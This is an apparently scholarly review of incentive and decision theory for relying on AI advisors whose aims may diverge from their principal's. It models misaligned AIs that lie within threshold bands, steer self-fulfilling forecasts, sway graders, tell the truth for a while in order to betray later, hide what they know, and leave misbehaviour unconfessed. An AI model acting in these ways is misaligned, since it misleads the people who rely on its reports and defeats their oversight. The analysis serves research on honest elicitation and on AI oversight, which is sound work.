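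### Delegating on expected value

A principal who has some idea of the AI's aims may not want to plan for the worst. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when she should hand over a decision to the AI if she has probabilities for its beliefs and values.

If an AI shares a person's values, it is rational for her to hand it every possible decision only if she totally trusts its beliefs. Total trust means that whenever she learns that the AI expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she comes to expect at least that amount too. If their values may differ, then under fairly general conditions she must also expect to agree with its choices. Whenever she would prefer one option to another after learning the AI's beliefs and values, the AI must prefer it too, which few people could say of an AI system.

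A particular kind of decision requires much less, because the AI's better information may outweigh its different aims. In one example, a box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225 with equal probability, and Alice can either open it and accept whatever is inside or leave it. Its average value is −$12.50, so on her own she leaves it. Bob is more risk-averse than she is, but he can look in another box and rule out one of the four amounts. If he decides for her, she gains about $23 on average, so she should hire him for any fee below that.

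Herrmann and colleagues set the fee at $50 and conclude that she should still hire Bob, but hiring him at that price would lose her money. The mistake comes from their scoring method, which counts an avoided loss as a gain. The method therefore counts the fee against Bob when he opens the box and in his favor when he doesn't. He opens it half the time, so the fee cancels out of his score. Comparing expected payoffs directly avoids the problem.

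In another example, a small difference in aims cancels an informational advantage. The box contains −$5, $3 or $8, and Alice earns $2 on average by always opening it. Bob can again rule out one amount, but he values every outcome either $4 more or $3 less than she does. If he decides whether to open the box, she earns about $1.92 on average.

Herrmann and colleagues also consider the AI's reach, meaning the options it has that the principal lacks. An AI that can find better opportunities may be worth using even if it chooses badly among them. In the extreme case, the principal would gain from an AI that tried to hurt her, provided its worst option was better than her best. Reach can also harm her if it gives the AI options much worse than any of hers.

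### What worst-case reasoning discards

The main objection to planning for the worst is that it ignores what the principal knows about the AI's motives. The loss is greatest when a report goes against the interests a misaligned AI would have. Suppose 90% of updates are safe, so she installs them by default, and the AI warns that one is unsafe. She thinks α is only 0.5, but she also thinks a misaligned AI would be working for the vendor and would always say "safe". The warning must then have come from an honest AI, and she should cancel the installation. If she planned for the worst, she would ignore the warning unless α was above 0.74.

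With the payoffs used earlier, installing every update is worth 0.5 on average. If she is right about the vendor, heeding warnings raises this to 0.635, but she loses that gain if she reasons from the worst case.

But she may be wrong about the motive. If a misaligned AI is instead a saboteur that inverts its signal, heeding its warnings lowers her payoff to 0.25. So she should heed them only if she thinks the chance that a misaligned AI is a saboteur is below about 35%. At α = 0.5, she can make that judgment without a full theory of what a misaligned AI would do.

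A principal who is confident about the wrong strategy can also leave an opening for an AI that learns how she reads its reports. In the squared-error case with α at 0.9, suppose she assumes that a misaligned AI always reports a probability of exactly 1. She ignores that report and takes all others at face value. A misaligned AI can then do nearly as much harm as before by reporting 0.999 or 0.001:

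| Her rule | Average squared error if the misaligned AI always reports 1 | The same, if it does its worst against her rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expects a misaligned AI to report 1 | 0.175 | 0.225 |
| Uses the trust region | 0.190 | 0.203 |

The first rule does better than the second only if she is at least 60% sure that a misaligned AI will behave as she expects. That confidence is easier to justify if the model's training has ended than if its developer keeps training it on her decisions, because further training could teach the model to exploit the first rule's weakness without anyone intending it.

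A decision-maker who doesn't know the AI's strategy can list the motives she can't rule out and plan for the worst of them, rather than assume a single motive or guard against every conceivable strategy. If only the vendor could have influenced the AI, she can heed its warnings and still be wary of its reassurances. If an attacker or a competitor might have tampered with it, she should limit how far its reports can move her beliefs in either direction.

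## Paying or training an advisor to report honestly

A trust region protects the principal from an advisor whose motives she can't change. Sometimes she or the AI's developer can change those motives by paying or training the advisor according to how its reports turn out. The aim is an incentive-compatible arrangement, under which honest reporting is the advisor's best choice.

### Scoring a forecast against the outcome

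Suppose the AI reports a probability r that an update is safe, and the principal later learns the outcome x, which is 1 if the update was safe and 0 if it wasn't. If she charges the AI the distance between r and x, an AI that believes the probability is 0.7 expects to lose 0.42 by reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 by reporting 1, so the charge rewards exaggeration.

The quadratic score, −(r − x)², is the Brier score with its sign reversed, and it doesn't have this fault. If the AI's belief is p, its expected score is

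−p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r² = −p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

The report affects only the last term, which is smallest when r equals p. A payment rule is a proper scoring rule if no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, and it is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that a fixed fee of $5 is proper, but such a fee gives the expert no reason to be accurate.

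All proper scoring rules have the same structure. For any given report, the expected score is a straight line when plotted against the AI's belief, because it is an average of two payments with weights p and 1 − p. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest AI with belief p. If honesty is always best, no line rises above G, and the line for report r touches G at r. A curve with this property is convex, meaning that it bends upwards like a bowl. Conversely, any convex curve gives a proper scoring rule if the principal pays

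S(r, x) = G(r) + G′(r) × (x − r)

where G′(r) is the slope of the curve at r. The rule is strictly proper if the curve has no straight stretches. For the quadratic score, G(p) is p² − p and the slope is 2r − 1, and the formula gives back −(r − x)². Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, use Gneiting and Raftery's version of this theorem, which goes back to McCarthy and Savage.

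The curvature of G determines how much a lie lowers the advisor's expected score. Under the quadratic score, misreporting a belief by 0.1 lowers it by the same amount anywhere on the scale. Under the logarithmic score, which is the log of the probability given to what actually happened, the same misreport lowers it more near 0 and 1. Because G is convex, an honest forecaster can also score higher on events it is sure about. Its expected quadratic score is −0.25 when its belief is 0.5 and −0.09 when its belief is 0.9.

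### An interest in the decision

A proper score guarantees honesty only if the advisor cares about nothing else. Suppose the principal installs an update whenever the reported probability is at least τ, and each installation is worth B to the AI. Its score is −k(r − x)², where k sets the stakes. If its belief p is below τ, an honest report means no installation. The cheapest lie is to report exactly τ, which lowers its expected score by k(τ − p)² and gains it B. It therefore lies whenever

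τ − p < √(B/k)

With B = 1 and k = 100, this band is 0.1 wide. If τ is 0.8, the AI reports 0.8 for every belief between 0.7 and 0.8, and reports all its other beliefs honestly. Raising the stakes narrows the band:

| k | Width of the band | Difference in pay between a safe and an unsafe update, after a report of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 15 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 60 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 240 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 6,000 |

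The penalty for a lie is proportional to the square of its size, while the gain from an installation is B regardless of the lie's size. Halving the band therefore requires quadrupling the stakes, k, and no finite k eliminates it.

A principal who knows B and k can allow for the band in her error model. If all beliefs between 0.7 and 0.8 are equally common, the AI's average belief when it reports exactly 0.8 is 0.75, which is too low to install. If she required 0.85 instead, the AI would report 0.85 for every belief from 0.75 to 0.85. Those beliefs average 0.8, so installing would be just worthwhile. She would no longer be overconfident, but she couldn't tell an update that the AI rates at 0.76 from one that it rates at 0.84.

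### Subtracting the advisor's gain

Boutilier (2012) proposes a more direct remedy in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*. His example is a division head who forecasts demand for a new product and gains influence if the company develops it. The company pays for the forecast but deducts what the forecaster gains from the decision. In the software example, the principal would deduct 1 from the AI's pay whenever she installs. This cancels the AI's gain from installation and leaves only the quadratic score, so the band disappears even if k is small.

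Boutilier calls such a payment a compensation rule and describes all the rules that work. Let d(r) be the decision that follows report r, and b(d, x) the advisor's gain from decision d when the outcome is x. Honesty is the advisor's best choice exactly when the payment has the form

C(r, x) = G(r) + G′(r) × (x − r) − b(d(r), x)

for some convex G. This follows from the earlier theorem. The advisor's total reward is C plus b, the total has to be a proper scoring rule, and every proper scoring rule comes from a convex curve.

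The choice of G determines what the advisor earns. The advisor may refuse to give a forecast if it expects to do better by staying silent and hoping the principal makes the decision it prefers. To prevent this, the principal must set G at least as high as what the advisor would expect if it made the decision itself. The lowest-paying such rule here pays the AI 1 when she doesn't install and nothing when she does. That removes the reason to lie without adding a reason to be honest. If she adds a quadratic score to the deduction, she also needs to pay a fixed fee of 1 + k/4, which is 1.25 when k is 1 and 26 when k is 100. A model in training can't refuse to take part, so its developer can leave out the fee.

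The principal doesn't have to announce her threshold in advance, because she can promise to deduct whatever the AI gains from her decision, whichever way she decides. Hiding the threshold without making this deduction reduces the AI's incentive to lie but doesn't eliminate it.

She does have to know the gain. If it is between 0.9 and 1.1 and she deducts 1, she is off by at most 0.1, so with k = 100 the band is at most √(0.1/100), or about 0.03, wide. If she deducts too much, the band is above the threshold, and the AI understates its belief to prevent an installation. Boutilier shows that if she knows each gain to within a range of width δ, the advisor can gain at most 2δ by lying. The proof, in a 2011 version of the paper, allows for the worst case, in which she underestimates the gain from one decision by δ and overestimates the gain from the other by δ. If she always uses the same point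 in each range, such as the midpoint, the advisor can gain at most δ. For the quadratic score, the report is then within √(δ/k) of the truth.

These remaining lies do limited harm, because they change her decision only when she is nearly indifferent. With the earlier payoffs of 1 for a safe installation and −4 for an unsafe one, installing at a belief of 0.77 instead of the required 0.8 lowers her expected payoff by only 0.15. Boutilier therefore suggests a curve that bends most sharply around the thresholds where a wrong decision would do the most harm.

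### When she sees the outcome of only one option

In Boutilier's model, the principal learns the outcome whatever she decides, and her decision doesn't affect it. In practice, a principal often learns only how the option she chose turned out. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that this gives even a disinterested advisor a reason to lie.

In their example, which Hudson (2024) retells in *Joint Scoring Rules*, one option succeeds with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.25. The principal chooses whichever has the higher reported probability and pays the advisor a logarithmic score for that option alone. If the advisor reports both probabilities honestly, she chooses the first option, and the advisor's expected score is −0.69. If it reports 0.2 for the first option and is honest about the second, she chooses the second, and its expected score is −0.56. The false report raises its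 expected score because the second option, though worse for her, is easier to predict. The scoring rule creates this incentive, since the advisor otherwise has no stake in her decision.

The known remedies cost her something. The simplest is to add a bonus for success. With x = 1 for success, the payment becomes

x − (r − x)² = 2rx − r²

An honest advisor now expects a payment of p² from an option that succeeds with probability p, so it earns more from better options. In the example, it expects 0.25 if she chooses the first option and 0.0625 if she chooses the second. Misreporting the chosen option's chance of success still lowers the advisor's expected payment by the square of the error. Othman and Sandholm derived this rule, and Chen and Kash show that it follows from the convex curve G = p². The bonus has to be at least 1, because with a smaller bonus the advisor could still prefer a very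 unlikely success to a moderately unlikely one. The advisor loses nothing by misstating the rejected option's chance of success, as long as she still rejects it.

With more than two outcomes, the principal can replace x with her own payoff u, scaled so that it is never negative, and r with the expected payoff U that the AI reports. This amounts to selling the AI shares in her project. By reporting U, the AI buys 2U shares that each pay u, for a total price of U². Each further share costs more than the last, so the AI stops buying when the price of the next share reaches the payoff it expects. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in *Decision Scoring Rules* that every payment that induces an expert to recommend the best option is a gift or sale of such shares.

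When the AI has its own interest in the decision, shares also distort its advice less than a quadratic score with similar stakes. Suppose the AI owns ten shares in an update that is worth 1 if safe and −4 if not, and gains another 1 from any installation. It recommends installing when 10 × (5p − 4) + 1 is above zero, or p is above 0.78. The threshold without that extra gain is 0.8, so its advice is wrong only in a band 0.02 wide. The quadratic score left a band of 0.1, even though the AI's pay varied by 60 between a safe and an unsafe update, compared with 50 here. The band is narrower with shares because the AI's expected loss from a bad recommendation is proportional to the distance between p and the threshold, not to the square of that distance.

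But Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the principal can strictly reward the expert only for revealing the recommended option's expected payoff, and for nothing else about that option, such as its variance or the probability of a particular disaster. If she paid for accuracy about those, the expert would again favour options that are easy to predict. She also has to express her preferences as a number, which Hudson considers difficult in general. Paying in shares can fail altogether if the outcome changes what she values or her ability to report it honestly. For instance, an AI paid according to her stated satisfaction might earn more by flattering her than by improving her decisions.

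If she wants honest forecasts for every option, she can choose at random. Suppose she picks the option with the better forecast 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time, then divides the score by the probability of the choice she made. A score for the rarely chosen option counts 100 times over. On average the AI receives

0.99 × (score for the first / 0.99) + 0.01 × (score for the second / 0.01)

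which is simply the sum of the two scores. Its reports can't raise this sum by changing her choice, so honesty about both options is strictly best. Chen and Kash prove that such a rule exists whenever every option has a positive probability, and that none exists if she always takes the best-looking one. In the simulations of *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022), learning agents quickly came to report accurately when decisions were random, while manipulation appeared when they weren't.

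Randomising means the decision maker must sometimes do what she believes is wrong. A hospital can't give one patient in a hundred a treatment it thinks is harmful just to keep its advisor honest. Lowering the probability to one in a million would make the bad choices rare, but the payments when they happened would be enormous, and a model in training would need a huge number of cases to learn from them. Hudson avoids randomising by scoring several advisors against one another.

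The principal also has to decide which outcomes to ask about. If she asks only whether an update will "fail", she may miss the difference between a minor fault and a lost database. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) proves that no score can reliably make a single advisor name the distinctions that matter to her decision, but that scoring two advisors together can.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

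A published forecast can affect the outcome even if the principal makes no decision. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high probability withdraw their money. If the AI reports r, the probability of a run becomes

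f(r) = r − 1.5 × (r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9)

A forecast r is accurate if it is a fixed point, meaning that f(r) equals r. Here the fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. But the AI gets its best expected quadratic score by reporting that a run is certain. That report raises the probability of a run to about 95% and has an expected score of −0.054, compared with −0.09 for an accurate forecast of 10% or 90%. The report exaggerates the danger and helps to bring down a bank that would probably have survived a forecast of 10%.

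The error can be substantial even when the forecast has little influence. Suppose 70% would be an accurate forecast, and each percentage point added to the forecast adds only a fifth of a point to the true probability. Under the quadratic score, the AI's best report is then about 77%, while the true probability is 71%. The gap under this score is at most the strength of the influence times the report's distance from 1/2, here 0.2 × 0.27, or about 0.05. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes, in which the distance between the reported and true probabilities (the square root of the summed squared differences) averaged 0.10.

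For two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as the principal likes if she knows a limit on the forecast's influence. But the penalty for the same mistake must then vary enormously across the probability scale. Suppose that changing the forecast by one percentage point moves the true probability by at most half a point, and she wants an error below 0.01. The rule that Oesterheld and colleagues construct then penalizes a mistake near 2/3 about 360 times as heavily as the same mistake near 1/2. They prove that penalties must grow exponentially in this way under any rule with such a guarantee. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

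A developer can also change how the AI learns. In each round, the AI makes a forecast, the developer records how often the event then happens, and training moves the next forecast towards that frequency. Training treats the frequency as fixed, so the AI gets no credit for influencing it. Under suitable conditions, this procedure settles at a fixed point. In the bank example, a first forecast above 60% leads to 90%, and one below 60% leads to 10%. Both are accurate, and the AI hasn't steered towards either, but what happens to the bank depends on the first forecast.

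Hudson lists several ways steering could still arise. A model might learn to search for the forecast with the highest expected score, or developers might keep whichever models score best, including those that score well by influencing events. A model trained only on historical data, where its forecasts could change nothing, might also start steering once it can influence the outcome. The principal could instead ask what would happen under each possible response to the forecast. This removes the forecast's effect through her response, but she observes the outcome of only one response, so the previous problem returns.

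### When the payment is training reward

For an AI, the payment is usually a reward during training, a number the developer's software uses to make some responses more likely than others. The theorems describe an advisor that maximises its expected payment. They apply to a trained model only to the extent that it keeps choosing the reports that would have earned the most reward, including in situations that training didn't cover. After deployment, the model may receive no reward, unless it values something like being consulted again.

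In the first stage of training, language models already learn from a strictly proper score, the logarithmic score, as they predict the next word of existing text. This score rewards accurate probabilities about what people write rather than about whether an update is safe. Later stages often reward whole answers, and a developer can add a score for honesty at that point.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The usual reward for a question with a known answer is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer the model knows. They had the model also state its confidence r and rewarded it with x − (r − x)², where x is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the quadratic score with a success bonus. As before, the bonus is necessary because the model chooses which answer to give, and training scores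 only that one. Without the bonus, the model could give an answer it knew to be wrong, state a confidence of 0 and receive a perfect score. With it, the model does best to give the answer it thinks most likely and state its true confidence.

On questions that require several steps of research, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 under the usual reward, and accuracy barely fell. On unfamiliar kinds of question the gap was about 0.2, so the calibration only partly carried over. The model was small, and the method needs questions whose answers the developer can check. The tests also gave the model nothing to gain from a false report, so they provide little evidence of whether it would report honestly when a false report would serve a vendor's interest.

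That interest may come from training. If the developer rewards the AI with 1 for every installation plus −100(r − x)² for accuracy, the reward creates the lying band calculated above. The developer then knows B and can apply Boutilier's rule by deducting 1 for every installation, which is the same as not rewarding installations. Compensating for the interest is much harder if the model acquired it by accident, because nobody knows what to deduct.

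The principal can check for a lying band without knowing B. If she installs updates rated 0.8 or higher, a model that exploits the threshold will report 0.8 unusually often and values just below it hardly ever. Fewer than 80% of the updates it rates at exactly 0.8 will be safe. If she announces a threshold of 0.7 instead, the cluster of reports should move to 0.7. If it stays at 0.8, it probably reflects a habit of using round numbers.

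In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its main answer with a confession saying which instructions it had followed, where it had fallen short and what it was unsure about. Another model scored the confession only for honesty, and this score did not affect the reward for the main answer. The model therefore lost no reward by admitting that it had cheated on the task.

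In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. The share of misbehaviour it left unconfessed depends on how often it misbehaved. If it misbehaved in a fifth of cases, for example, it failed to confess to 22% of its misbehaviour. Confessions also can't reveal mistakes that the model hasn't noticed. The separation of rewards may not hold in deployment either. If the principal rejects an update whenever the AI confesses to a careless examination, an AI that favours installation has a reason not to confess.

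### Influence over the grader

A judge can make mistakes, and an advisor can learn to exploit them. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, calculates how much of this an honest arrangement can tolerate. Suppose that, with a grader it couldn't influence, the advisor would expect to earn at least γ more from an honest report than from any lie. Let D be the most it can gain from the principal's decision, L the largest difference that the grader's verdict can make to its pay, and ε the most by which its report can shift the probability of any verdict. Honesty remains its best choice if

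γ > D + 2Lε

One Lε covers reports that sway the grader, and the other covers reports tailored to a bias the grader already has. Della Penna shows that the advisor can gain the full 2Lε in the worst case.

Suppose pay ranges from 0 to 1, so L is 1, and let γ be 0.3 and D be 0.1. If ε is 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.2 and the guarantee of honesty holds. If ε is 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.5 and the guarantee fails. Raising the pay tenfold in the second case doesn't help, because γ rises to 3 but the right-hand side rises to 4.1. Higher pay can outweigh the advisor's interest in the decision, but it increases the reward for misleading the grader in the same proportion as the reward for honesty.

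The principal therefore needs to base the grade on evidence that the advisor can't write, such as hidden tests, execution logs or a later audit. She can still use the report to make her decision. She doesn't need such evidence for every report, because auditing a random share of them reduces the advisor's influence in proportion. If she audits half of them, ε falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Doubling the pay then makes γ 0.6 and the right-hand side 0.5, which restores the guarantee.

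## Learning from a track record when the advisor wants to be trusted

A principal rewards accuracy even if she pays nothing for advice, because she relies more on advisors that have been right before. An advisor that wants to influence her later decisions therefore has a reason to choose its reports for their effect on its record. An AI has the same reason if its developer will withdraw it once people stop trusting it.

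### Reporting to gain weight

Bayarri and DeGroot (1989), in *Optimal Reporting of Predictions*, found that under supra-Bayesian updating, an expert who wants as much weight as possible can often gain by misreporting. Their principal hears forecasts from several experts and gives each expert a weight. As Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) explain in *Reputational cheap talk*, once the outcome is known, she multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to it, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule if each weight is her probability that the expert's forecast is the right one to use.

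Suppose an AI believes that an update is safe with probability 0.6, while the other advisors all say 0.5. Let w be the AI's weight and r its report. The principal's own forecast is the weighted average

F = w × r + (1 − w) × 0.5

If the update proves safe, the AI's new weight is w × r / F. If it proves unsafe, the new weight is w × (1 − r) / (1 − F). The AI expects the first result with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4, and its expected weight is highest when

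F / (1 − F) = √(0.6 × 0.5 / (0.4 × 0.5)) = 1.22

which makes F about 0.55. This target doesn't depend on w. Like the advisor in Liu and Sinchaisri's model, the AI reports whatever brings the principal's average to the number it wants, or as near as it can get:

| The AI's weight | Its best report | The principal's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
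| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

An AI with almost no weight reports certainty, because it has little to lose if it is wrong. When an AI has almost all the weight, it can gain little more, so it moves its report towards the others' to avoid losing weight to them. Its report approaches 0.55, where the odds are the geometric mean of its own odds and the others'. An AI with half the weight reports almost exactly what it believes, though this is a coincidence.

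Bayarri and DeGroot also identified the only utility functions that always make honesty the best choice. One is the logarithm of the odds of the expert's weight. Observing the outcome multiplies those odds by a factor proportional to the probability the expert assigned to it, so taking the logarithm turns the reward into a logarithmic score, which is proper.

The principal can choose how to update an advisor's weight, even though she can't choose what the advisor values. In *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, Roughgarden and Schrijvers consider rules that multiply an expert's weight by some function of its forecast and the outcome. They show that an expert who wants a high expected weight will be honest exactly when that function is a proper scoring rule. A common alternative cuts the weight in proportion to the distance between forecast and outcome, which leads every such expert to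 report 0 or 1. When the paper was written, FiveThirtyEight, a website that rated pollsters, relied mainly on that kind of error.

With honest experts, the standard deterministic method of following the weighted majority makes at most about twice the error of the best expert in the long run. If the experts exploit the distance rule, its error can approach four times the best expert's. A proper rule that Roughgarden and Schrijvers tested limits this to about 3.4 times. Their model assumes that experts care about the size of their own weight rather than their share of the total, and an expert that wants a larger share can still have some reason to misreport under a proper rule.

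### An enemy that tells the truth for now

A track record can also keep a dishonest advisor truthful, at least for a while. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a principal who deals repeatedly with an advisor whose motives she doesn't know. In Valsecchi's summary, the advisor is either a "friend" or an "enemy", and the principal can check each report afterwards. An enemy may then tell the truth to build a reputation and use it later for a profitable lie.

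A two-round example shows when the AI would lie. Suppose the AI always knows whether an update is safe, and half of all updates are. In each round, the principal states a probability that the update is safe and loses the squared error multiplied by the stakes, which are 100 in the second round. With probability 0.8 the AI is a friend and tells the truth. Otherwise it is an enemy and gains whatever the principal loses.

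The enemy lies on the second update because it no longer has a reason to protect its reputation. If the principal still thinks the AI is a friend with probability 0.8, she gives the false report a probability of 0.8 and loses 0.64 × 100 = 64. If she had already caught the enemy lying, she would ignore the report, state 0.5 and lose 25. The enemy's reputation is therefore worth the difference between these losses, which is 39.

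On the first update, a principal who expects the truth from both types believes the report completely, so a lie would cost her the full stakes. The enemy tells the truth if those stakes are below 39 and always lies if they are above 125. In between, it lies some of the time:

| Stakes on the first update | Chance that the enemy lies | Principal's belief in the report | α after the report proves true |
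|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 80 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 150 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

When the stakes are 20, she can rely on the report completely even though the AI may be an enemy. But she learns nothing about α, the probability that the AI is honest, from the report's accuracy, because an enemy would also have told the truth. A true report is evidence of honesty only if an enemy might have lied.

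Sobel thinks reputation is one reason long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts. The principal benefits from the enemy's truthfulness while it lasts, and she can prolong it by keeping each decision small compared with the business still to come. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) write that in such models advisors usually build trust early, then destroy it by exploiting it. In their own model, a spy holds back from using secret information in order to seem ignorant, which leads the target to act more openly. An AI could likewise have a reason to hide how much it knows.

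### An honest advisor that fears looking biased

Concern for reputation can also make a well-meaning advisor lie. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, gives the example of a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, the policy maker will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her later advice. She may therefore recommend a policy that she thinks is wrong. (This is the economist Stephen Morris, not the decision analyst who derived the multiplication rule.)

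In Morris's model, a good advisor shares the principal's aims and a bad one always wants to push her belief the same way. Suppose again that the AI's examination is 90% accurate, the prior is even and α is 0.8, and that a biased AI always says "safe". If the AI says "safe" and the update turns out to be safe, α still falls slightly, to 0.78. If it says "unsafe", α rises to 1, even if the update turns out to be safe. Morris proves that the direction of these changes is general. In any equilibrium where reports carry information, the report that a biased advisor favours never improves the advisor's reputation, even when it proves accurate.

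An honest AI that has seen a good signal therefore has to choose between helping with the current decision and improving its reputation. The principal's loss is again the squared error of her stated probability. If the AI says "safe", she states 0.77 and her expected loss is 0.11. If it falsely says "unsafe", she states 0.10 and her expected loss is 0.73. The lie raises her expected loss by 0.62 now, but it gives the AI a perfect reputation for the next update, which lowers her expected loss on that update from 0.105 to 0.090. Lying is worthwhile only if the next decision is more than about 42 times as important as this one.

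That is a large ratio, but the principal's response can make the problem worse. Once she expects false warnings, she pays less attention to warnings, so a false warning does less harm to the current decision, and the honest AI loses less by giving one. Morris shows that if the later decision is important enough, no information gets through in the earlier one, because both types of advisor want to look honest. Information is lost completely only when the current decision is relatively unimportant.

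Morris finds that a longer relationship has mixed effects. An honest advisor would eventually earn a good reputation by telling the truth, but a patient advisor also loses relatively little by telling a few lies now to earn it sooner. In some cases, no informative equilibrium exists even when the good advisor is extremely patient and the bad one extremely impatient.

The result depends on the principal suspecting a bias in one known direction. If the bad type is a saboteur that wants her to believe the opposite of the truth, accuracy improves an advisor's reputation, and the good advisor can always be honest. An advisor that values telling the truth for its own sake has less reason to lie, which is one argument for training honesty directly. It would also help if the advisor could prove afterwards what it had seen, since an AI that attaches the test log to its report doesn't have to choose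 its verdict to look impartial.

Morris also asks whether the principal would be better off ignoring the record. Keeping a record restrains biased advisors and helps her identify them, but it may also lead honest ones to misreport. Keeping it is better when the current decision matters enough for the honest advisor to tell the truth anyway. Otherwise, the principal might learn more if someone else made the later decision without seeing how the advisor had behaved earlier.

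### Wanting to look accurate

Ottaviani and Sørensen study an advisor that has no stake in the decision and wants only to seem well informed. The principal sees the advisor's report, later sees the outcome, and uses both to judge the advisor's ability. They prove that full honesty is still almost never an equilibrium when signals vary continuously.

The simplest case has two signals and two outcomes. An advisor that doesn't know its own ability then does best to report whichever outcome is more likely, since being right improves its reputation. Suppose 90% of updates are safe and the AI's examination is, on average, 80% accurate. After a bad signal, the update is still safe with probability

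0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69

so the AI says "safe". It would report a bad signal honestly only if the proportion of safe updates were no higher than its average accuracy. The principal therefore loses the warnings in exactly the cases where a fault would surprise her most.

When the signal is numerical, the advisor shifts its report towards what the principal already expects, because she is likely to attribute an extreme report to noise. Once she allows for this, the reports become less precise. In one of Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples, there is an equilibrium in which the expert says only whether its signal is above or below the prior mean. Suppose the principal expects 20 faults with a variance of 16, and the AI's noise has a variance of about 4. The AI would say "fewer than 20" whether it found 12 faults or 19, and she would estimate about 17 in either case. If it had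 reported the number it found, she would have estimated 13.6 or 19.2 respectively.

A calibration check wouldn't reveal the lost information. If the AI reports the best estimate its message supports, the reports are right on average, and regressing outcomes on them shows no bias. To detect the loss, the principal would need the AI's private signal, which should still help predict the outcome after she accounts for the report.

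An advisor that knows its own ability may exaggerate instead. Better-informed experts tend to hold more extreme beliefs, so a bolder report makes an expert look more able if the principal takes it as the expert's honest belief. Valsecchi describes a model by Prendergast and Stole in which the same expert first overreacts to new information, to look talented, and later refuses to change its mind, because a large revision would suggest that its earlier forecasts were poor. A principal who follows an AI's forecasts of one event over several months should therefore not treat their stability as evidence that little has changed.

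### The laboratory test

In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) tested the theory with balls that had a coloured shell and a hidden coloured core. Each ball came from one of two equally likely urns. In the informative urn, shell and core always matched, while in the other the shell's colour was unrelated to the core's. A reporter saw the shell and sent a report. An evaluator saw the report and the core, then judged how likely the ball was to have come from the informative urn. The reporter earned more when the evaluator thought this more likely. Blue cores were more common in both urns, and reporters could misreport an orange shell as blue but not the reverse.

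If the evaluator trusts the reporter, a report that matches the core makes the informative urn 2/3 likely, and a mismatch rules it out. The reporter should therefore report the likelier core colour:

| Share of blue cores | Chance of an orange core after an orange shell | Expected rating for reporting orange | For reporting blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 80% | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

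As the theory predicts, reporters were more honest when 60% of the cores were blue than when 80% were. But many misreported even at 60%, where honesty can be an equilibrium. Biased senders in the cheap-talk experiments, by contrast, revealed more than equilibrium predicts.

The evaluators had trouble learning how reporters behaved. When 80% of the cores were blue, reporters had a stronger incentive to say "blue" whatever they saw, and they did so more often. A correct report of "blue" was therefore weaker evidence that the reporter had good information, but evaluators responded more strongly to accuracy in that case. Meloso and colleagues show that people would make this mistake if they assumed that an accurate report was truthful.

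When a program that believed every report replaced the human evaluators, reporters learned to tell the truth in the condition with 60% blue cores. Replacing the human evaluators with a program that began with no fixed view of reporters' honesty and learned from their reports did not change how reporters behaved. A predictable, trusting evaluator can therefore encourage honesty, but only where honesty is already in the reporter's interest, and a principal with something at stake may not want to be so trusting.

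### Messages with two meanings

So far we have assumed that the principal learns whether each report was true. If she doesn't, even an endless record may leave her uncertain. *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2022) considers a sender that receives many independent signals about one fixed fact, each 75% accurate. An honest sender passes them on, and a malevolent one reverses each of them. If 75% of the messages are "1", either the fact is 1 and the sender is honest, or the fact is 0 and the sender is malevolent.

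Suppose the fact is whether a software library has a hidden flaw, and an AI reports the result of a new test every day. After 1,000 days, about 750 of its reports say "flawed". The likelihood of this record is the same under both explanations, so the principal has only her prior beliefs to separate them:

odds of a flaw = prior odds of a flaw × α / (1 − α)

With an even prior and α at 0.8, she puts the probability of the flaw at 0.8, and another thousand reports won't change that. If she had started with a prior of 0.1, she would now put it at 0.31. If she had been certain that the AI was honest, a few dozen reports would usually have settled the question.

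A sender that always wants her to believe "1" can ignore its signals and say "1" at random 75% of the time, which matches an honest sender's record when the fact is 1. With the same α and an even prior, she then believes with probability 0.83 that the fact is 1. If only 25% of the messages say "1", she can be sure that the sender is honest and the fact is 0, because a sender with this bias would never produce that record.

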